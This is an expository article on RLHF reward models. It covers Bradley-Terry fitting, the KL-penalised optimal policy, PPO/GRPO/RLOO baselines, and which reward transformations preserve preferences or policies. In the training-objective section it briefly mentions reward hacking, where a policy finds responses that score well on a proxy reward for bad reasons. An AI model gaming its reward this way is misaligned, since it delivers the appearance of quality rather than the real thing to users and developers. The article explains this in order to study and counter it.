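# Equivalent reward functions: when reward models with the same rankings produce different policies

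## From human comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers in pairs, a second model turns their choices into a scoring rule called a reward function, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Two reward functions are equivalent, in the loosest sense, if they rank answers in the same order. Equivalent reward functions often produce different language models, and the differences arise in the steps between a person's choice and a change in the model.

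A language model takes a prompt, the text that a user supplies, and generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training makes some responses more probable and others less.

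The classic recipe dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised up to November 2026) describes it in three steps. Engineers first fine-tune a base model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. Then they collect human comparisons (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this) and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model generates responses to prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to update the language model. A frozen copy of the language model from before this last step serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

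### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a function $r(x, y)$ that assigns a number to each pair of prompt $x$ and response $y$. In practice it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into that number.

The training data contain no such scores. As Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out, labellers often find it hard to score a response directly, so they look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Getting from picks to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. With the strength written as $e^{r}$,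 the chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the gap between the two responses' scores. If the gap is 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response's chance rises to 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3.

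This is an assumption about how people choose. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time, because gaps add up. Real labellers' choices may not fit this pattern. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

To fit the model, engineers pick the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeller chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss to minimise is

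$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is $-(1 - \sigma(\text{gap}))$, that is, minus the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong outcome. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 3 therefore exerts a pull of about 0.05, while a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin exerts a pull of 0.95. With many labels on the same pair, the pulls from the two sides balance when the predicted chance of winning equals the observed share of wins. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes reward-model training in just these terms, as adjusting win probabilities until they match human win rates. If 75% of labellers prefer one response, the gap that fits best is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

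The usual score for a finished reward model is accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the labels. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between the rewards for the two responses.

### The training objective and its optimum

The obvious objective for the last step would be the highest possible expected reward. The trouble is that the reward model is only a proxy, fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and a policy under enough pressure will end up at responses that score well for bad reasons. Wu and colleagues add that an unrestrained policy can lose what it learned in pre-training. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the reference policy:

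$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ moves probability onto responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference policy, where it started.

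This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt, and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is just the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that the reward $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ plus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Put this in place of the reward in the objective, and the reference policy cancels:

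$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalised.

The formula is easier to read as odds between two responses:

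$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose that only two responses are possible, that the reference policy produces the better one 20% of the time, and that the reward gap is 1.1, as in the example above. With the same reward model and the same preferences, the optimal policy produces the better response 43% of the time when $\beta = 1$, 69% when $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% when $\beta = 0.1$.

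Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm from 2023, uses this solution to avoid training a separate reward model. It expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities and fits those to the comparisons. For the ordinary pipeline, the formula describes the ideal result of training. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the network cannot represent $\pi^*$, in which case training can at most find the best policy that the network can represent. $Z(x)$ is also a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate, so nobody computes $\pi^*$ directly. An algorithm has to work towards it from samples, and algorithms with the same target policy can do this in quite different ways.

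### How a policy gradient gets there

Most of these algorithms are policy gradient methods. They draw responses from the current policy, score them, and nudge the network's parameters so that the good ones become more probable. For the reward part of the objective, the direction of the nudge is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big].$$

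The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of the response $y$. The bracket in front of it is the advantage, the response's reward minus a baseline $b(x)$. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

The baseline reduces noise in the update. If three sampled responses have rewards of 7, 8 and 9 and there is no baseline, the update pushes up the probability of all three, the worst almost as hard as the best, so a response can gain probability just because it was sampled. These accidental pushes cancel over enough samples, since probabilities must sum to one, but real batches are small. With a baseline of 8, the update pushes the first response's probability down, leaves the second alone and pushes the third up. Any baseline that depends only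 on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged, so in theory the choice affects only the variance of training.

One of the main differences between algorithms is how they compute the baseline. The simplest option is an average of recent rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also draws a group of responses, but it subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

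Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the default in RLHF, uses a learned value function instead. This is a separate network, typically as large as the policy, that predicts at every token of a response how much reward is still to come. Engineers train it by regression on the rewards that the policy's own responses receive. In the simplest version, the advantage at a token is the reward that followed minus the reward that the value function predicted. Different tokens of one response therefore get different credit, although the reward model scores the response only once, at the end. The drawback is that engineers have to train a second large model, whose targets shift as the policy changes.

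PPO's other contribution is clipping. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability when it was sampled. If the advantage is positive and the ratio has risen above $1 + \varepsilon$, the gradient for that token becomes zero. The same happens if the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below $1 - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 10% stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 12%. If the token's probability has instead fallen, its gradient is not clipped. GRPO keeps this clipping but drops the value function.

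PPO and RLOO usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss as a separate term. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Learned reward models no longer supply all of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a shift towards verifiable rewards, where a fixed program checks the answer instead of a reward model, and credits GRPO with roughly halving memory and compute by removing the value function. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code, but much of what people ask of a language model can't be checked this way. For open-ended tasks, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still takes its main reward from a Bradley-Terry model trained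 on human preferences. Some recipes use both kinds of reward, including the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that popularised verifiable rewards.

The optimiser is now very often GRPO, whatever the source of the reward. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses a typical set-up, with eight responses per prompt, PPO-style clipping and a KL coefficient of 0.04. If all eight responses receive the same reward, their advantages are all zero.

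A reward model can also be a language model that reads responses and gives its judgement in words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a generative reward model as the main signal for GRPO and compared several ways of turning its judgements into numbers. Scoring each response on its own produced rewards that covered only about a quarter of the available range within each group. Using the judge's raw preference logits (the scores behind its verdict) produced near-maximal rewards for marginal or nonexistent differences in quality. Both problems concern the spacing of the rewards rather than which response ranked higher. Plain verdicts on pairs of responses worked best.

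### More in the numbers than in the comparisons

Suppose one reward model gives two responses scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 101 and 102. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns the second response a 73% chance of winning in both cases, so comparisons between these responses can't favour either model, however many are collected. A third model, with scores of 1 and 4, predicts a 95% chance but ranks the responses in the same order, so its accuracy on this pair is the same.

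Labellers choose the better of two responses, but a policy gradient method draws one response at a time and computes an update from its numerical reward. That reward has a level and a scale, and the update depends partly on features of it that no labeller chose. Wu and colleagues observed that PPO can turn two reward models with identical preference information into different policies, because a constant shift in reward leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but affects PPO. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it puts the scores of likely responses too close together.

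## What it means for two rewards to carry the same preferences

Adding a constant to a reward preserves the gaps between the scores of different responses. Moving the scores of likely responses closer together changes the gaps and preserves only the order. Either change could be said to keep "the same preferences", but the answer depends on whether one wants to know only which responses are preferred or also by how much.

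Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and five rewards that all put A above B and B above C:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Chance of choosing A over B | Chance of choosing B over C | Coin toss between A and C, against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1 against 1: tie |
| (12, 11, 10), shifted | 0.731 | 0.731 | 11 against 11: tie |
| (4, 2, 0), scaled | 0.881 | 0.881 | 2 against 2: tie |
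| (2, 1.9, 0), B close to A | 0.525 | 0.870 | 1 against 1.9: B is better |
| (2, 0.1, 0), B close to C | 0.870 | 0.525 | 1 against 0.1: the toss is better |

The chances come from the Bradley-Terry formula. The last column compares the average reward of a coin toss between A and C with the reward of B. A policy that produces A half the time and C half the time is this gamble. Because the reward part of the training objective is an average, the column shows whether that policy scores higher on the reward part than a policy that always produces B.

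All five rewards have the same accuracy on any set of labelled pairs from these responses.

### Five relations, from strict to loose

In the table below, $r$ and $r'$ are two rewards, $b(x)$ is a constant that may depend on the prompt, and $c$ is a positive number that is the same for all prompts. Two rewards that satisfy one relation also satisfy every relation below it.

| Relation | Formula | Question that both rewards answer alike |
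|---|---|---|
| Identical rewards | $r'(x,y) = r(x,y)$ | What is this response's score? |
| Shift equivalence | $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x)$ | How often do labellers choose A over B? |
| Affine equivalence | $r'(x,y) = c\,r(x,y) + b(x)$ | Which gamble, or which policy, is better? |
| Order equivalence | $r'(x,y_1) > r'(x,y_2)$ exactly when $r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2)$ | Which response ranks higher? |
| Same best response | $\arg\max_y r'(x,y) = \arg\max_y r(x,y)$ | Which response is best? |

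Only identical rewards agree on levels. Levels matter when, for instance, an engineer discards every response that scores below 5, which would remove all three responses under (2, 1, 0) and none under (12, 11, 10). They also matter when someone compares responses to different prompts, which Wu and colleagues advise against doing with a learned reward. Suppose a response to a question about tax scores 2 and a response to a question about gardening scores 1. Adding 5 to every gardening score reverses that order but doesn't change any comparison between two answers to the same question.

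Shift-equivalent rewards predict the same frequencies for people's choices between responses, because the constant cancels in every reward gap and leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. The same holds for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. In this model, a labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then repeats the process with the remaining responses. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reproduces the proof, in which the shift multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by $e^{b(x)}$, and this factor cancels. For example, the probability that a labeller ranks three responses in the order A, B, C is 49% under both (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10). Doubling the first set of rewards to (4, 2, 0) raises it to 76%.

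So doubling the scores changes the predicted choices, but it doesn't change which gamble is better, because the average of $c\,r + b$ is $c$ times the average of $r$, plus $b$. Two rewards related in this way, with $c > 0$, are affinely equivalent. The constant $b$ can differ from prompt to prompt because a policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt therefore raises every policy's average reward by the same amount.

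Order equivalence permits far more transformations. It allows any strictly increasing function of the scores, and the function can differ between prompts. Such a function can turn a tie between B and the coin toss into a clear win for either one.

The loosest relation requires two rewards to agree only on the best response. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both rank A first but order B and C differently. A policy that always gives the best response will give A under either reward.

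### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists and philosophers drew the same distinctions long before reward models existed. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and any transformation that keeps the order represents the same preferences equally well.

Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only the order of the utilities matters, 5 can be replaced with 10. The averages are then 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better, even though the outcomes are still ranked the same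 way.

A ranking alone gives no meaning to the distances between options. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed asking about gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, a person choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and adjust the odds until the person is indifferent. If the lottery then gives Cardiff with probability 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is therefore 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

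Those two scales differ by a positive affine transformation, $u' = 4u + 1$, the only kind of change that preserves preferences over gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person behaves as if maximising the average of some utility function if their preferences over gambles obey a few principles, such as that they can compare any two gambles and that their preferences contain no cycles. The resulting utility is cardinal, meaning that its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, but the ratios between differences in utility are not.

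The same procedure works on the running example. Ask what chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as B for certain. The answer is

$$p = \frac{r(B) - r(C)}{r(A) - r(C)},$$

which is 0.5 for (2, 1, 0), (12, 11, 10) and (4, 2, 0), but 0.95 for (2, 1.9, 0) and 0.05 for (2, 0.1, 0). To an economist who only asks about gambles, the first three rewards in the table are one utility function written in three ways, and the last two represent quite different tastes.

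### Choice frequency and strength of preference

In a Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards describes how often people choose one over the other. The training objective averages these rewards as if they were utilities over gambles, but differences that reflect choice frequencies are not guaranteed to match differences in utility.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which how often a response is preferred does not reflect how much better it is. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would both win nearly 100% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same reward gap, even though the medical correction matters far more.

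Five labellers said how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, giving a direct measure of importance across more than 25,000 judgements. One model was then trained on the payments and another, by DPO, on which response won. On held-out pairs, the payment-trained model's squared error in predicting payments was about 56% lower than the DPO model's. The payments were hypothetical, and some of this advantage is to be expected because only one model had seen payments in training. Still, if choice frequencies already measured strength of preference, the difference should have been small.

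Pooling many people's choices can even reverse their average preference. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) studies a population in which most people mildly favour a response and a minority strongly dislike it. Suppose 70% value it at 1 relative to the alternative and 30% value it at −4. The average is −0.5, so on average people are better off without it. But if each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, the response wins 51.7% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to the pooled choices will give it the higher score. Strengthening the minority's dislike hardly changes this, because the win rate never falls below 51%, however negative the average becomes. This affects what "the same preferences" can mean, because two populations with opposite average utilities may produce the same choice frequencies.

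### A different scale for each prompt

One more relation sits between affine equivalence and order equivalence. Let the scale factor vary with the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = c(x)\, r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad c(x) > 0.$$

Within any single prompt, the two rewards rank all gambles the same way. Across prompts, they may rank policies differently, because the factors set how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another. Standard GRPO applies such a factor when it divides by the spread of rewards in each prompt's group.

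Whitfill and Slocum's leading example compares two models on three prompts. Model A removes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B's answers to the other two are slightly better written, an improvement worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A has the higher total reward because it gains 100 where model B gains 0.4. Multiplying the rewards on the medical prompt by one thousandth shrinks model A's gain to 0.1, which gives model B the higher total. This rescaling doesn't change how answers to the same prompt are ranked, or any preference between gambles on those answers.

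They prove that two rewards put all policies in the same order only if multiplying one by a single positive factor and adding constants gives the other. The holiday procedure explains most of this. If the rewards agree about gambles within a prompt, they place each response at the same relative position between the worst and the best, so apart from constants they can differ only by a scale factor for each prompt. Agreement about trade-offs between prompts then forces these factors to be equal. So no algorithm that learns only which response won can always find the best policy among those it could reach, because the winners don't reveal how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a gain on another.

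The exchange rate matters because training apparently can't improve every prompt at once. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked on 100 validation examples, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss.

Decision theorists have an older version of this problem. Two people may have identical preferences over every holiday and every lottery, yet a trip to Cardiff may be worth more to one than to the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one may think Cardiff a dream come true while the other thinks it the best of a bad lot. Each person's choices among their own options can't settle this. Likewise, comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't show how much a response to one prompt is worth relative to a response to another. That requires judgements that compare responses across prompts.

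Restricting the form of the reward can make order equivalence a stricter condition. Aouad and colleagues aim only to recover the correct order of average utilities, but they concentrate on rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), w \rangle$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. The order of two responses then depends on the sign of $\langle \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2), w \rangle$. If the comparisons are varied enough for these differences to point in nearly every direction, only a positive multiple of $w$ gives the right sign every time. Two rewards of this form that order responses the same way therefore differ only by a single positive factor. Aouad and colleagues note that this determines the class of policies that training with a KL penalty can produce, though not which value of $\beta$ goes with which policy.

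### When the data suffice for the use

Which relation matters depends on which rewards the data can distinguish and what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put both into one framework. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns the data it would generate, given unlimited samples. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, data from that source cannot distinguish the two rewards. They call the division of all rewards into such indistinguishable classes the invariance partition of $f$.

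A use of the reward is a function too. Write $g(R)$ for the result that someone wants to compute from the reward, such as a trained policy or the name of the best response. It has its own invariance partition, whose classes contain rewards that are interchangeable for that purpose. If $R^*$ is the true reward and $R'$ is whatever reward a learning algorithm settles on, the data are sure to suffice when

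$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

for every pair of rewards. In other words, each class of $f$ must fit inside a class of $g$. Skalse and colleagues then call $f$ "no more ambiguous than" $g$.

The five rewards of the running example show how the test works. Let the use be the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, starting from a reference policy that gives the three responses equally often. That policy produces A 67% of the time under (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10), 87% under (4, 2, 0), 49% under (2, 1.9, 0) and 78% under (2, 0.1, 0). The use therefore separates the rewards into four classes, with only the original and its shifted copy together. Three possible data sources fare as follows:

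| Data source | Rewards that it cannot tell apart | Enough for this policy? | Enough to name the best response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings without errors | All five | No | Yes |
| Choices between gambles without errors | (2, 1, 0), (12, 11, 10), (4, 2, 0) | No | Yes |
| Exact Bradley-Terry choice frequencies | (2, 1, 0), (12, 11, 10) | Yes | Yes |

Preferences between gambles reveal a lot about the distances between rewards, but they don't determine the policy, because they leave the unit of reward free and, with $\beta$ fixed, the unit affects the policy. They would be enough for picking the policy with the highest average reward from a given list.

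Skalse and colleagues explain why error-free rankings do worst. Bradley-Terry labellers make more mistakes when the gap in reward between two options is small, so their mistakes carry information about its size. A labeller who never errs chooses A over B every time, whether B is worth 1 or 1.9.

If a result depends on the reward only through an intermediate object, such as a ranking, it can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same object. A reward model trained only on error-free rankings will still output gaps of a definite size between scores, but those sizes come from the network and how engineers trained it, and no later processing can turn them into evidence about people's preferences.

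The framework assumes unlimited data and labellers who behave as the learning algorithm supposes, which real people don't quite do. The user must also choose $g$, and that choice can change the answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses the related problem of inferring a reward from someone's behaviour. A mismatch between the inferred reward and the person's real motives hardly matters if the aim is to imitate the behaviour, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to learn what the person wants.

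A training algorithm can also be treated as a use of the reward, with the policy update as its result. Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if, on a fixed set of prompts and responses, it makes identical updates for any two equivalent rewards. By "equivalent" they mean shift equivalent, which is also what they mean by reward models with identical preference information. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) are equivalent in this sense. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1.9, 0) have the same rankings but different preference information, since the first predicts that labellers choose A over B 73% of the time and the second predicts 52%. If an algorithm trains different policies from (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10), the difference comes from the algorithm, because the two rewards carry the same preferences. Different policies from (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1.9, 0) may correctly reflect the difference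 in preferences.

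## What comparison data determine about a reward

If two reward models rank responses alike but space them differently, the spacing may reflect what people prefer or how engineers collected the data and trained the model. With unlimited labels from people who choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the fitted gaps between rewards would match the true gaps. In practice, reward models usually learn from one label per pair, so several other things influence the gaps.

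### The level cancels

For $n$ labelled pairs, the Bradley-Terry likelihood is a product with one factor per pair:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big).$$

Adding any function $b(x)$ of the prompt to the reward doesn't change the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Each factor in the likelihood depends only on that difference, so the likelihood doesn't change either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives this proof and concludes that the labels supervise only differences between rewards.

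A trained reward model still gives the responses to each prompt some average score. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the standard design as $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b_s$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, $w$ is a list of weights and $b_s$ is a constant. The constant cancels in every difference between two rewards, so the loss never changes it. The rest of the average is a by-product of adjusting $w$ and $h$ to separate chosen from rejected responses, which also shifts the average score of any prompt whose representations happen to point along $w$. If answers about tax score higher on average than answers about gardening, the difference doesn't reflect any labeller's judgement.

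The same thing can happen within a prompt. Suppose labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D then leaves the likelihood unchanged. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that this is close to the normal situation. Each response typically appears in a single comparison, which gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, whereas estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had played over 26,000 matches on average. A reward model makes up for the missing comparisons by giving similar scores to responses with similar representations, and this generalisation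 determines the gap it assigns between A and C.

Comparisons across prompts would fix the reward levels of different prompts relative to each other. Sun and colleagues tested this kind of comparison in simulation, pairing a response to one prompt with a response to another. This produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs did, with the largest advantage when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. But an open-source reward model labelled the pairs. If its developers trained it on within-prompt comparisons, its labels across prompts depend on levels that no human judgement fixed. The evaluation also only used the reward models to pick the best response to each prompt, so it didn't test whether the levels had become meaningful.

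### Centring

The usual remedy is to choose a level by convention. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, consider only rewards whose average over a fixed distribution of prompts and responses is zero. This removes one constant for the whole function but leaves the constants for individual prompts free. If tax and gardening questions are equally common, adding 5 to every gardening score and subtracting 5 from every tax score keeps the overall average at zero. Removing those constants takes a separate average for each prompt:

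$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\big],$$

where $\mu$ is some agreed distribution over responses, such as the reference policy. If $\mu$ gives three responses equal weight, the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both become (1, 0, −1). The rewards (4, 2, 0) become (2, 0, −2), so centring does nothing about scale.

Centring makes reward levels reproducible but not comparable across prompts. The average answer to every prompt scores zero by construction, though it may be excellent on one prompt and useless on another. The zero point also depends on $\mu$.

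Engineers can instead push scores towards zero during training. Xie and colleagues tested one such method, a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch centred on zero and discourages extreme values. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of labelled response pairs, was 72.23% with the penalty and 72.25% without it. One would expect little difference, because accuracy depends only on which response in each pair scores higher.

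### Scale comes from the noise

Econometricians met the problem of scale when they began to model how people choose between, say, a bus and a car. In their theory a person takes the option with the highest utility, as transport planners' teaching texts such as TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory* explain. An analyst observes only part of that utility and treats the rest as random. Write the utility of a response as $r(x,y) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ for whatever varies between people or occasions. A labeller prefers A to B when

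$$r(x,A) + \varepsilon_A > r(x,B) + \varepsilon_B,$$

so the chance of choosing A is $\Phi\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$. Statisticians call $\Phi$ the link function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general model in this way, by assuming that the noise in the difference follows a logistic distribution with its scale parameter set to 1.

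That 1 is a choice of unit. If both the rewards and the noise double, every labeller makes the same choices. Analysts therefore fix the size of the noise by convention and measure everything else against it. The SAS manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains this convention, citing Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*. In a standard logit model each $\varepsilon$ has variance $\pi^2/6$, about 1.6, so the fitted coefficients are about 1.3 times as large as they would be with a variance of 1.

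If a labeller's true gap is $u$ and the noise has scale $s$, the labeller picks the better response with frequency $\sigma(u/s)$ and the fitted gap is $u/s$. A more careful labeller has a smaller $s$, so the same tastes produce larger fitted gaps. Sun and colleagues generated their simulated labels with frequency $\sigma(k \cdot \Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in the labelling model's scores and $k$ runs from 0.5 to 10. An exact Bradley-Terry fit would return gaps of $k \cdot \Delta r$, which are twenty times larger at $k = 10$ than at $k = 0.5$, although the underlying scores are identical. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) could likewise describe two groups of people with the same tastes, the second labelling with half the noise.

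Labellers may also be careful on some prompts and hasty on others, in which case the fitted scale varies by prompt. A reward model would then show wider gaps between the rewards of responses on prompts where labellers make fewer mistakes, regardless of how much the choice between those responses matters.

The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. This table gives the gap implied by various choice frequencies under three link functions, with the gap at 75% set to 1 in each column:

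| Share choosing the better response | Logistic noise | Normal noise | Noise spread evenly over an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The three columns agree on the order of the gaps and disagree a good deal about the large ones.

Data on a single pair can't settle which column is right, but data on three responses can help, because the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, A should beat C 88% of the time under logistic noise, 89% under normal noise, and 96% under evenly spread noise. The last is easy to rule out. Telling 88% from 89% would take several thousand labels on one pair, and nobody collects that many.

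With enough data, though, additivity goes surprisingly far. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes that the link function is completely unknown, except that it is the same for all pairs. Suppose two sets of gaps both explain the data, so that some increasing function $m$ converts one into the other. If the gap from A to B is $u$ and the gap from B to C is $v$, the gap from A to C is $u + v$ in the one set and $m(u) + m(v)$ in the other. Hence

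$$m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v).$$

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all $u$ and $v$ in a range are $m(u) = a\,u$ with $a > 0$. Given at least three responses per prompt and sufficiently varied comparisons, choice frequencies therefore determine the gaps up to one common factor, without any assumption about the shape of the noise. They can't determine that factor, because the noise distribution is unknown, and scaling the gaps and the noise by the same amount leaves the frequencies unchanged.

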